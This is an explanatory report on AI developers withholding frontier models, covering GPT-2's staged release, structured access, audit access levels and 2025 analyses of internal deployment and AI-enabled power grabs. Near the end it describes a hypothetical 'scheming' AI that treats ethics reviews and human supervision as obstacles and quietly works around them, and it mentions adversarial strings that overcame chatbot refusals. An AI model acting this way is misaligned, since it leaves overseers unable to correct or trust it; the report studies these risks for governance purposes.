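# Withholding advanced AI from the public: concentration of power and loss of outside scrutiny

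## What holding a model back means, and who could gain power from it

A developer withholds an AI model when it builds the model but doesn't release it to the public. It may limit use to its own staff, or share the model with companies and government bodies it chooses. For several years after ChatGPT appeared, developers generally opened a model to everyone when they announced it. Xataka (2026), a Spanish technology site, reports that this changed in 2026, and that the most capable models now go first to users the developer trusts and later, perhaps, to everyone else. Google, for example, at first offered its Gemini 4 Argon only to selected cybersecurity workers.

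Developers usually cite safety as the reason for holding a model back. A model that can find flaws in software or help design a pathogen can do great harm if misused, and restricting access reduces the number of people who could misuse it. Critics answer that the same decision gives a few people a tool others lack and makes it hard for outsiders to see how they use it. The safety concern and the critics' objection can both be valid for the same model.

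### Models, weights and access

A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model predicts text and carries out tasks well. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and enough hardware to run them has the model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far.

Most people never have access to a model's weights. They use an app, or their software sends requests to the developer's servers through an API (application programming interface). The developer can log their requests, block some of them and close their accounts. This is usually called structured access, a term that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits to a researcher named Shevlane.

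Outsiders learn about a model largely from its system card, the developer's published report on its capabilities, tests and safeguards. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) notes that such documents often accompany a release. A developer that withholds a model may therefore never publish one for it.

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test frontier models independently of the companies that make them. CAISI recently changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

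### The forms of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out the standard scheme, which ranks systems from fully closed to fully open, mostly by whether people reach them through a website, an API or a download. The disputes of 2026 are more about who gets access, so the list below, ordered from least open to most, is slightly different.

| Form | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
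| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal deployment | Only people inside the organisation that developed it | Change it, switch it off, never mention it |
| Restricted access | Organisations or people whom the developer or a government picks | Set terms for each user and revoke access |
| Staged release | A widening group of users, or everyone but with smaller or weaker versions first | Watch for harm and stop before the next step |
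| Safeguarded version | The public, except that the developer blocks answers on dangerous subjects or hands them to a weaker model | Tighten or loosen the blocks |
| General access | Anyone who signs up, under ordinary rules of use | Monitor use, ban accounts, withdraw the model |
| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware, who can also alter the model | Almost nothing, since the copies are out |

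These categories are less distinct in practice. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the developing organisation, where it is used for real work and is no longer being built. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) collects other definitions, which allow access for a few outside experts. It also notes that an internal model may be released to the public later or never. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both appear to have been used internally before release, so a period of internal use is normal. The dispute is about how long that period lasts and whether public release follows.

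The same set of weights can also fall in several rows at once. According to Xataka, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has added safeguards in biology, cybersecurity and AI research. Versions used inside companies can differ even more from the public one, so someone who tests the public version learns only part of what the internal one can do. Developers often give their own researchers "helpful-only" versions, which Kwon and Casper describe as built to comply with any request. They may also connect these versions to company code and let them launch training runs.

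Restrictions can also fail. Stability AI planned to let people try its image generator Stable Diffusion on hosted servers before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to Solaiman.

### Why a developer might hold a model back

The two dangers are that people might misuse the model and that the developer might lose control of it, meaning that it acts outside its instructions and staff cannot reliably stop it.

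A second reason to hold back a strong model is that a rival can copy it by asking it huge numbers of questions and training a cheaper model on the answers, a technique known as distillation. Third, computing power is scarce, and the developer cannot use chips for research while they are serving a very large model to millions of customers. Fourth, a government may order it. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two models for almost three weeks to comply with US export controls, Xataka reports.

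These cases look alike from the outside because the public sees only that the model is unavailable. They also overlap. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a set of interviews, one participant predicted that companies would keep their largest models unreleased because serving them is unprofitable and releasing them makes it easier for others to distil them. The companies would instead distil the models themselves and sell the cheaper results. These reasons have nothing to do with danger, but a company in that position could truthfully add that the model is also risky, and it would probably be more comfortable announcing safety as the reason. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* observes that some leading firms have presented stricter licences as responsible gatekeeping, which may be sincere but is convenient for the firms whether or not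 it is.

The motives for holding a model back are hard to tell apart. In 2026, for example, Anthropic adopted a policy that let it silently degrade a product's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. It reversed course after researchers complained, as Konwinski recounts in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. A user who got a poor answer under that policy could not have known whether it came from a safety filter, a commercial defence or an ordinary mistake.

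Over time, outsiders can get a slightly better idea of why a developer is withholding a model. A chip shortage should ease as data centres open, and should show up in prices and usage limits. A government order has a date and often a document. Fear of copying should lead a developer to hide things that pose no danger to the public. If danger is the real reason, release should follow once the safeguards pass their tests. But outsiders cannot use the model to check those tests, so danger, the most common explanation, is also the hardest to verify.

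Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, adds that companies also hold models back because launching them takes a lot of work (classifiers, legal review, user interfaces) and because they fear that each stronger model will anger people worried about their jobs.

### Power and market share

Concentration of power means a lasting shift of the ability to decide or coerce towards a few people, beyond the reach of ordinary checks. This is more serious than a large market share, which lets a firm raise prices and squeeze its suppliers. That firm's customers can still leave, and a competition authority can still take it to court.

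Market share and what the literature calls exclusive access can exist without each other. A model that is never sold has no market share, but its few users have exclusive access if nobody else can match what it does. A developer could also serve most of the world's chatbot users and hold no special power over them, provided that they could all use the same model its staff use.

Konwinski worries mainly about a "permissioned frontier", where a handful of companies choose who may work with the best systems and which lines of research they allow. That is a real power, but a researcher denied access has lost an opportunity, not been coerced. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists a graver risk, that insiders misuse a highly capable system with no one outside watching. Evidence that companies control who can do research does not by itself show that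 insiders will misuse their systems.

### Three claimed harms and how to test them

**A wider capability gap.** The capability gap is the difference between the best model that a developer or its partners can use and the best model that the public can use. Withholding widens it directly, and may also widen it through research. If a company uses its best model to build the next one, then internal deployment is, as Kwon and Casper put it, upstream of everything the public later gets. Patel adds that when progress speeds up, the same delay in months covers a larger difference in ability. Suppose, for illustration, that the public always gets a model six months late and that ability on some scale doubles at a steady rate. Insiders are then ahead by a factor of 2^(delay ÷ doubling time), which is 1.4 if ability doubles every twelve months, 2 if it doubles every six, and 4 if it doubles every three.

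The best support for this claim would be a growing gap between the best internal and best public models on the same tests, repeated over time. Some one-time comparisons exist. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports one that shows a gap in a single skill. On a CAISI test of attacks on software flaws, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic shared only with selected organisations, scored 57.2, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's public GPT-5.5.

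OpenAI has since released something closer to a series. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's internal figures for perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read OpenAI's graph as showing a large improvement up to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to the next internal model. He also warned that perplexity captures only the first phase of training, and so misses at least half the picture.

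The claim would be weaker if the delay before release stayed short and steady, or if rivals and open-weight developers matched each withheld model within weeks. Commercial pressure, leaks and the industry's habit of boasting all make that more likely. But of the 20 interviewees in *AI Researchers' Views* who clearly answered, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, and these were predictions.

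**Influence through governments and defence contractors.** An army that wants a capability nobody sells has to ask the developer for it. The developer can then trade access for contracts or a say in the rules. Contractors who build the model into their products also come to depend on it. Governments can gain power over the developer too, if officials decide who gets the model and the company complies.

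If withholding models gives suppliers influence over agencies, we would expect agencies to receive models on terms the public cannot see, find that they cannot switch suppliers, and then write rules that suit their supplier. It would count against the claim if agencies bought by open competition and changed suppliers freely. The influence should also be stronger for withheld models than for models on general sale, because otherwise withholding is not the cause.

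*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) supplies evidence in both directions. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" that tells its Claude models, among other things, to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately. It covers the "mainline, general-access" models, and the paper quotes a remark that military models "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". The paper concludes that different rules apply to the military, though the remark shows only that they might. In February 2026, however, the Defense Department demanded Claude for all lawful purposes and Anthropic refused. The government then publicly named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which it has done to no other American company. A supplier with a firm hold on its customer would not expect such treatment, so the dispute is better evidence of a government's power over a developer.

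Withholding a model reduces outside scrutiny, meaning examination of the model, or of decisions about it, by people the developer does not control. Once a model is on sale, users complain, academics test it, journalists write about it and competitors look for weaknesses. Kwon and Casper argue that internal deployment produces none of these signals, so information gets out only when the company chooses. Evidence for this would be serious faults in withheld models that come to light late, or only through the developer's own account.

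The claim would weaken if independent testers had full access to unreleased models and could publish what they found. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a step in this direction, saying that Anthropic, which he runs, has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's. A few months earlier, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (2026), Asawa and Gonzalez had objected that developers still choose which third parties get access, what they may test and how much becomes public. Government testing does not resolve this either, because the American centre has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press.

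The loss of outside scrutiny also makes the other two claims harder to judge. If nobody outside the developer can measure an internal model, a lack of evidence for a growing gap is only weak evidence that the gap isn't growing.

### The case for keeping models closed

Wide release has risks too, because it gives more people the power to do harm. If a model can break into hospital computers, giving it to everyone is a poor way to address the problem that only a few people have it. Solaiman treated the trade-off between sharing power and limiting harm as central to every release decision. The trade-off is hardest for open weights, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the copies. Partly for this reason, Seger and colleagues, whose work *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* summarises, recommended against unrestricted release of the most capable models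 and proposed staged or gated access.

Withholding a model does more to prevent misuse than to prevent loss of control. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources who described a debate over reserving future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Patel goes further, arguing that if a company's monitoring is too weak to release a model to the public, it is also too weak to let that model build its successor. His argument is strong when the risk comes from the model's own behavior or from poor monitoring. It is weaker when the risk comes from malicious users, because a company has few staff and knows who they are, while the public includes people who will try many phrasings to get instructions for making a weapon.

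A developer can also withhold a model without withholding knowledge about it. Asawa and Gonzalez compare frontier AI with nuclear weapons, though they warn against taking the comparison too literally. Governments kept weapon designs secret, but enough independent scientists understood the physics to warn the public and argue with officials. Asawa and Gonzalez say that with frontier AI, fewer and fewer people outside the companies know how the best systems are made or what they can do.

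## 2019 to 2024: staged release and what outsiders can check

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of coherent text, but declined to release the full version. According to *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (Zhang, 2019, The Gradient), no AI lab had previously refused to open-source its work on safety grounds. OpenAI shared much of what it knew about the model in a technical paper, but withheld the weights, the training data and the training code.

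Even that broke with custom. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, explains that researchers normally put their code and trained models online for anyone to download. Other researchers could then check that a model performed as its makers claimed, and build on it.

### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI trained the full GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) says the company feared the model would be used for misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse and spam. OpenAI conceded that other researchers could reproduce the model and that it wasn't sure its decision to withhold the full model was right. It hoped few groups would reproduce it at first, leaving time for a debate about publishing such systems,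 and promised to return to the subject in six months.

The February announcement gave no date for releasing a larger model. OpenAI began using the term "staged release" in May, when it revised its stance, as MIT Technology Review reported. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's long report on the episode, presents staged release as the plan from the beginning, which is slightly generous to OpenAI.

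| 2019 | Largest public version | What came with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | A large set of sample outputs from all four sizes, and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A template agreement for sharing models with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and the final report |

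OpenAI chose four outside partners to study the larger versions of GPT-2 before their release. Cornell University studied how readily people believe machine-written news, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute studied use by extremists. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could detect the model's output. The partners had access under a non-commercial agreement, through a secure interface for generating samples, or both.

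Only some of their findings favoured release. OpenAI reported in November that people surveyed by the Cornell researchers rated the credibility of text from GPT-2's 355-million-parameter version at 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version at 6.72 and the full model at 6.91. The company took the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. But the Middlebury team had retrained versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and showed that the retrained models could generate propaganda for each ideology.

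Meanwhile OpenAI watched public forums where people had organised disinformation or harassment before. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical skill, and a few explicit plans, but no large-scale misuse. Solaiman and colleagues caution that state agencies and skilled criminals are hard to observe, and that several governments had already experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. OpenAI had also not yet released the full model, so the monitoring could mostly show how people had used the smaller ones.

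The detector recognised the full model's text about 95 percent of the time. If 100 of the 10,000 posts on a website are machine-written, and the detector is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds of post, it catches 95 of the 100 but also flags 495 of the 9,900 posts that people wrote. About five in six of the flagged posts are therefore human-written. In August OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate. It released the full model without a defence that met this standard, so by then it presumably thought the danger was modest.

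*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described academic language researchers' reaction a day after the announcement as largely negative. Critics called the model nothing special and the secrecy a bid for press attention. Zhang took the danger more seriously but thought secrecy was the wrong remedy. He argued that restricting access may be the only defence against an engineered virus, but that a tool for deception loses most of its power once people know it exists, as happened with Photoshop. He also argued that researchers need open code to verify extraordinary claims, and he feared that other labs would follow OpenAI's example. If OpenAI wanted a delay, he wrote, it should commit to a release date.

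The delay was fairly easy to get around. Two graduate students trained a comparable model with about $50,000 worth of free Google cloud computing, according to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*. They published it, partly to show that outsiders could do so. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also trained a copy and meant to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. According to *Addendum*, a post about what appears to be the same attempt, the copy performed significantly worse than the original. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. When it released the full model in November, larger language models were already public, and OpenAI said it was completing the staged release to give others a full test case.

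Nobody can say whether GPT-2's nine-month staged release prevented any harm, because nobody knows what an immediate release would have led to. But it shows how quickly outsiders can catch up when the methods are public and the computing is cheap.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large general-purpose models, points out a weakness in such partnerships, which is that testers may fear losing early access if they share unflattering results. It recommends audits during staged release, with a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. Adding testers would also have drawbacks. Solaiman and colleagues found that every agreement took detailed negotiation, and warned that each extra partner makes a leak or a hack more likely.

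### Openness, monopoly and racing

The argument over GPT-2 was mostly about what the public might do with it. A few years earlier, when OpenAI was new, people had worried more about who would control advanced AI, and openness seemed like the solution. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, noted that many feared concentrating the power to create AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks) in a few hands.

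In the 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Bostrom asked whether openness would be beneficial. By openness he usually meant releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. He expected mostly benefits in the short run, because code costs almost nothing to copy and more people could use it.

Over a longer period, openness could slow research, because a company that cannot keep an idea to itself earns less from it. Bostrom gave several reasons why companies published anyway. Talented young researchers preferred employers who let them build a reputation. The company that had an idea first kept a head start while others learned to copy it. It might also own something that the idea made more valuable, as when a mining company invents a better way to extract ore and its own deposits gain value. In 2017 these incentives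 were strong enough that most leading developers published a good deal.

Bostrom's main concern was what would happen as developers neared very advanced AI. Openness may make it less likely that a small group monopolises the benefits. It may also make the race so close that no developer can win while using a safety method that slows it down or reduces performance. A developer twelve months ahead of its nearest rival could spend six months applying a safety method and still finish first. If openness had cut the lead to two months, it would lose the race by taking the same precaution.

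This argument depends on the leader using its extra time to work on safety. If it uses that time to get further ahead, secrecy only makes a monopoly more likely.

When a developer publishes its methods, rivals learn from them and the race becomes closer. If the developer instead sells access to a finished model, the public gets the capability and rivals learn much less, although they may train their own models on its outputs. Bostrom's worry about racing is therefore a better argument for keeping methods secret than for withholding a finished model from the public. He favoured partial openness, in which outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals. A developer could allow that without publishing any code.

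### Access without the weights

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued for letting people use a model without giving them a copy. A trained model is both information that people can copy and a tool they can use. Publishing the weights gives away both, but a developer that runs the model on its own servers can offer only the tool and limit how people use it.

Shevlane argued that publishing only some of the information about a model gives a developer less control over its use than offering the model as a hosted service. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to generate text, because its replies were often offensive. People either could not use the chatbot or found substitute code online and had full use of it. With its hosted service for GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, OpenAI generally allowed uses such as extracting keywords from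 a passage, banned spam, and judged social media posts case by case. It could also change these rules later.

One objection is that this gives the developer a great deal of power. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access and require developers to admit outside researchers. He also questioned whether giving everyone a technology spreads power evenly. Handcuffs are widely available, but they mainly help the police, who have the legal authority to use them. Employees cannot install surveillance software to monitor their boss. A person who downloads a model can use it but gains no say in how others do.

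Shevlane's point about existing power is convincing for surveillance but weaker for a general-purpose model, which can help a small company write software it could not otherwise afford. Having others set the rules also requires institutions to do it. Shevlane suggested a shared platform on which an independent body would decide about access to many developers' models, but he described structured access as still in its infancy, and each developer decides about access to its own models until such a body exists.

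In September 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft. Microsoft (2020) called the licence exclusive, and in the same announcement described the deal as a way to expand its platform that "democratizes AI technology". OpenAI (2020) did not use the word "exclusive", and stressed that customers of its API would see no change. The two accounts are compatible, because Microsoft gained rights to the technology for its own products while other companies could still pay to use GPT-3 if OpenAI approved them. Microsoft therefore did not have exclusive access in the sense of a capability that others could not match. But the licence put it in a better position than every other customer, and it also supplied OpenAI's computing, including the supercomputer used to train GPT-3.

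Releasing a model can also serve commercial ends, so a developer's motives are as hard to infer from a release as from a refusal to release. In October 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, emailed his board to propose releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to act before Stability AI or someone else did, and thought the release would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new ventures to raise money. Willison (2026) quotes the email, which came out in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*.

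### GPT-4 and the shrinking public record

Outsiders waited nine months for GPT-2's weights, but in the meantime they could read how the model worked. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 to paying customers and published a technical report that left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. The company cited competition and safety as reasons for the omissions. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later.

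A month earlier, Altman had given a broader reason for releasing models in steps in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). He argued that people, policymakers and institutions learn about AI by living with it, so releasing gradually stronger systems gives them time to adapt and to write regulation. He added that this approach makes society less likely to get only one chance to handle a very powerful system correctly. OpenAI had a similar but more modest aim in GPT-2's release, hoping that the delay would give people time to become warier of what they read.

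This reasoning is hard to reconcile with keeping strong models internal. If a developer skips several releases, the public learns nothing from them and then faces a larger jump in capability. But Altman also wrote that the balance of benefits and harms might shift, and that OpenAI would then significantly alter its plans for continuous deployment.

People could use GPT-4, but researchers found it poorly suited to research. Willison (2023) reported the language researcher Anna Rogers's argument that scientists cannot meaningfully study closed models and should not have to compare their own work with them. A developer can also change or withdraw a hosted model. In 2023 OpenAI gave researchers less than a week to move off Codex, its model for writing code. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* objected that this made their earlier results impossible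 to reproduce. With the weights, researchers could have kept running the old version.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities created the Foundation Model Transparency Index to try to measure how much developers disclose. They score each company on 100 indicators covering topics such as training data, computing, risk testing and how people use the model. They published three editions between 2023 and 2025.

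| Edition | Average score out of 100 | Companies | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | 37 | 10 | The researchers searched for public information themselves |
| May 2024 | 58 | 14 | Same indicators, but companies submitted reports and could disclose new information |
| December 2025 | 40 | 13 | Revised indicators, with new ones on data acquisition, usage and monitoring |

The average score rose in 2024 partly because the new procedure let companies gain points by answering the researchers' questions. The fall in 2025 coincided with new indicators and a different set of companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The researchers nevertheless concluded that transparency had deteriorated. Individual scores in 2025 varied widely, from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney.

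A high score also shows only that a company disclosed information, which outsiders may be unable to verify. The index grades companies on their flagship models, so it reveals little about a stronger model that a company withholds.

### Marginal risk and the case against disclosure

Publishing a model's weights gives outsiders far more to examine than any report does. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that the danger of publishing them should be judged by marginal risk, meaning the harm an open model adds beyond the harm people can already do with closed models, web search and other existing tools. A model that explains how to write a phishing email adds little risk if anyone can find a template online and spam filters catch most of those emails.

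"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) proposes a framework for estimating marginal risk. The analyst first names a specific threat, then assesses how serious it already is and how well existing defences work. The analyst then gives evidence that open models make the threat worse, estimates how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Many earlier studies of misuse fell short of this framework, according to the paper. Some studies of biological weapons, for instance, showed that a model could provide worrying information but didn't check whether it was already on the internet.

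Developers reply that disclosure helps attackers and rivals. Users can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards or use it to develop attacks on closed models. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) used open models to find strings of text that overcame refusals, and some of these also worked on commercial chatbots. When OpenAI published its detector for GPT-2, it admitted that adversaries could use it to learn how to evade detection.

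Comparing each release only with what is already out can also miss a large increase in risk that builds up over several small steps. In the Cornell ratings of GPT-2, credibility rose by 0.65 points from the 355-million-parameter version, which was public in May, to the 774-million version, and by only 0.19 from there to the full model. The full model looks nearly harmless compared with the version just before it, but its rating is 0.84 points above that of the May version. Kapoor and colleagues' scheme can handle this only if the analyst keeps the starting point fixed.

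The developers' reply is strongest for weights and weaker for test results, incident reports or a description of who has access, since these rarely help anyone rebuild a model. For this reason, Shevlane, who opposed handing over dangerous models, thought blanket secrecy would usually be unnecessary. Open weights do not guarantee full transparency. *Open for Business* (2023) found that companies applied the word "open" to very different offerings, some of which provided only minimal transparency.

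### What an outsider can check at each level of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access that auditors can have to a model. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's internal calculations and retrain it. Grey-box access allows some of what white-box access does. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, code, training data and the results of the developer's own tests.

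| Access | What an outsider can do | What remains hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company report only | Look for gaps and weak methods in the published account | Everything the company left out |
| Queries | Put questions to the model and study its answers | Abilities that the safeguards conceal |
| Partial internals | Test a version without refusals, retrain it under supervision, see some internal data | Whatever the developer excludes |
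| Full weights with documents | Repeat the company's tests, alter the model, inspect its workings and training data | How people will use it in practice |

Suppose a company claims its new model gives no serious help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. In terms of marginal risk, help could be defined as serious if it makes people noticeably more successful than they would be with the internet alone.

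Outsiders who have only a company's report can still examine the design of its test. In January 2024, OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, a study of 50 biology experts with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group, chosen at random, had the internet, and the other half had the internet plus GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant. Readers can see that each comparison had only 25 people on each side. A test that small can easily miss a real effect, so the result does not establish that GPT-4 gave no help. It is also weak evidence about the much stronger models that followed. Readers cannot go through all the participants' answers to check whether the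 graders scored them fairly, or learn of tests that OpenAI chose not to publish.

An outsider who can query the model can run a separate test. One clearly dangerous answer would be strong evidence against the claim, but no number of refusals would settle it. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the chance of success per attempt is at most about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence (roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts). Even at 1 percent, someone who tries another 300 times has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. This limit also applies only to prompts like the tester's, and a cleverer phrasing might work far more often. Most importantly, refusals are evidence about the safeguards. The model may still contain the dangerous knowledge, which matters if someone later steals the weights or gets access to an internal version without those safeguards.

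Partial access to a model's internals helps testers distinguish what it can't do from what it refuses to do. The developer can provide a helpful-only version, so that testers can measure what the model knows without refusals hiding it. Testers can also retrain the model on related material to see whether a weak ability becomes a strong one. The Middlebury team did this with GPT-2 and extremist writing, and learned things that the standard model's output would not have shown. The developer doesn't have to hand over the weights for this. Shevlane suggested that researchers upload their analysis tools for the developer to run, or that the developer give approved researchers deeper access under a promise of confidentiality. Either way, testers have to trust that the version on the server is the one the company uses.

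Access to the full weights and documents removes much of that dependence. The tester can repeat the company's experiments, search the training data for dangerous material that the company said it had removed, and examine the model for knowledge that its answers do not reveal. Casper and colleagues noted that auditors could do such work in a secure facility, which reduces the risk of leaks. Even with this access, the tester would need a trial with people to learn whether the model's advice helps anyone in a laboratory.

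If a company keeps a model for its own staff and lets no one else query it, outsiders again have to rely on the company's report. They are in a worse position than with GPT-4, because no customer can later find an answer that contradicts the report. Testing the public version helps little if the internal one is stronger or has fewer safeguards. Outsiders can check whether the report is consistent with what is known about earlier models, hope that an employee speaks up, or press for the kind of access that auditing schemes proposed in 2026 would provide. Critics of the GPT-2 decision had to wait nine months before they could test OpenAI's fears on the full model. If a model is never released, critics have no release to wait for, and if the company publishes no report either, outsiders may not even know what it claims.

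## 2025: models kept for internal use and the risk of a seizure of power

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 for only nine months. By 2025, some researchers expected AI companies to keep far stronger models for their own use, possibly for good, and to say little about them. Two reports from April 2025 describe how this could give a few people power over everyone else. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examines how companies might use AI systems that only their own staff can access. It was written for Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country.

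Both reports are about AI much more capable than anything that existed in 2025. Davidson and colleagues assume systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They argue that advanced AI would make it easier for leaders to seize power, but make no claim about how many would want to. The strength of their case therefore depends on how plausible each step is.

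### Why companies might stop releasing models

Stix and colleagues expect more internal deployment, meaning use only by the developer, because a strong enough model may be worth more to the developer if it isn't sold. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers an AI company has. A model that could do their jobs might take a company from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, which could be worth far more than the income from subscriptions.

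Competition gives companies another reason to keep models for internal use. If the first company to build AGI can capture most of the profits, it won't want rivals to buy access to its best system for their own research. It may also stop publishing news of its progress so that rivals don't speed up. The company Safe Superintelligence has said that its only product will be a safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Stix and colleagues infer that it probably won't release any of the systems it builds on the way.

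Most companies cannot afford to keep all their models for internal use. They need customers to help pay for their chips, and a company with nothing on sale has to persuade investors to cover the whole cost. So the prediction is more plausible for a company's best model than for everything it makes.

There is little evidence from the past. Stix and colleagues found a few cases in which a company had a model for months before the public did, and Davidson and colleagues add two more.

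| Model | Time inside the company before release | Limits of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | About six months | OpenAI's own account of one model |
| Voice Engine, which imitates voices (OpenAI) | More than a year | A narrow tool, which OpenAI used partly for safety research in that time |
| An early Anthropic model | At least six months | An employee's remark that in May 2022 the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT, which came out that November |
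| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | About three months | The chief executive's later recollection of when the company developed it |
| o3 (OpenAI) | At least four months | OpenAI had demonstrated it in December 2024, so the public knew it existed |

These cases do not show that delays were getting longer, since GPT-4's six months came before Sonnet's three. They also show little about what the companies did with the models. Employees may have spent most of those six months testing GPT-4, or they may have used it every day to write code, and only regular use would have given OpenAI much of an advantage. The sample is also biased because it includes only models that someone later mentioned, so a model that a company kept for two years and never disclosed would be missing from the table.

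### What an internal system may be allowed to do

Stix and colleagues admit that their account of internal systems is speculative, because companies publish so little about them. They expect such systems to differ from public ones in their safeguards, their permissions and the work they do.

A company can start using a model internally before adding any safeguards. Safeguards often make a model less useful, so staff have a reason to want fewer of them. The company also risks less damage to its reputation than with a public product, because outsiders may never learn that an internal tool is unsafe. If it also tests internal systems less thoroughly than public ones, it may discover a dangerous ability only when an employee runs into it.

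Permissions probably matter more. A customer's chatbot has no access to the developer's own computers, but an internal system might read the company's code and the design of its monitoring tools, write the code that trains the next model, and put that code into use without a person's approval. Together, these permissions would let the system change how the company trains and supervises later models. In 2025 good practice was for an engineer to review AI-written code, but Stix and colleagues doubt that engineers can keep up once AI writes most of the code.

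Staff might also give an internal system more work over time, first asking it questions, then handing it part of a project, and eventually letting it replace whole teams.

A company that keeps a model for internal use can open it to all staff, to chosen teams, or only to its leaders. Restricting access reduces the number of people who could misuse the model, but also the number who would notice misuse. Someone who can write the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each request, could tell the model to serve that person's interests. In a milder case at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the system prompt of the chatbot Grok 3 for a time included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Grok was a public product, and the instruction soon made the news. If a model were used only inside a company, only employees would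 be in a position to find such an instruction.

Stix and colleagues also worry that an AI system could gather power for itself by "scheming", by which they mean secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. If asked to improve AI research, such a system might come to treat ethics reviews and human supervision as obstacles and quietly work around them. A company could lose control of its AI in this way even if everyone there means well. The rest of their argument, like Davidson and colleagues' report, is about people who use obedient AI for their own ends.

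### How much a delay is worth

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough measure of the capability gap. The research organisation Epoch AI compiles it by combining results from many tests into one score. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so withholding a model for six months would create a gap of about 7 points.

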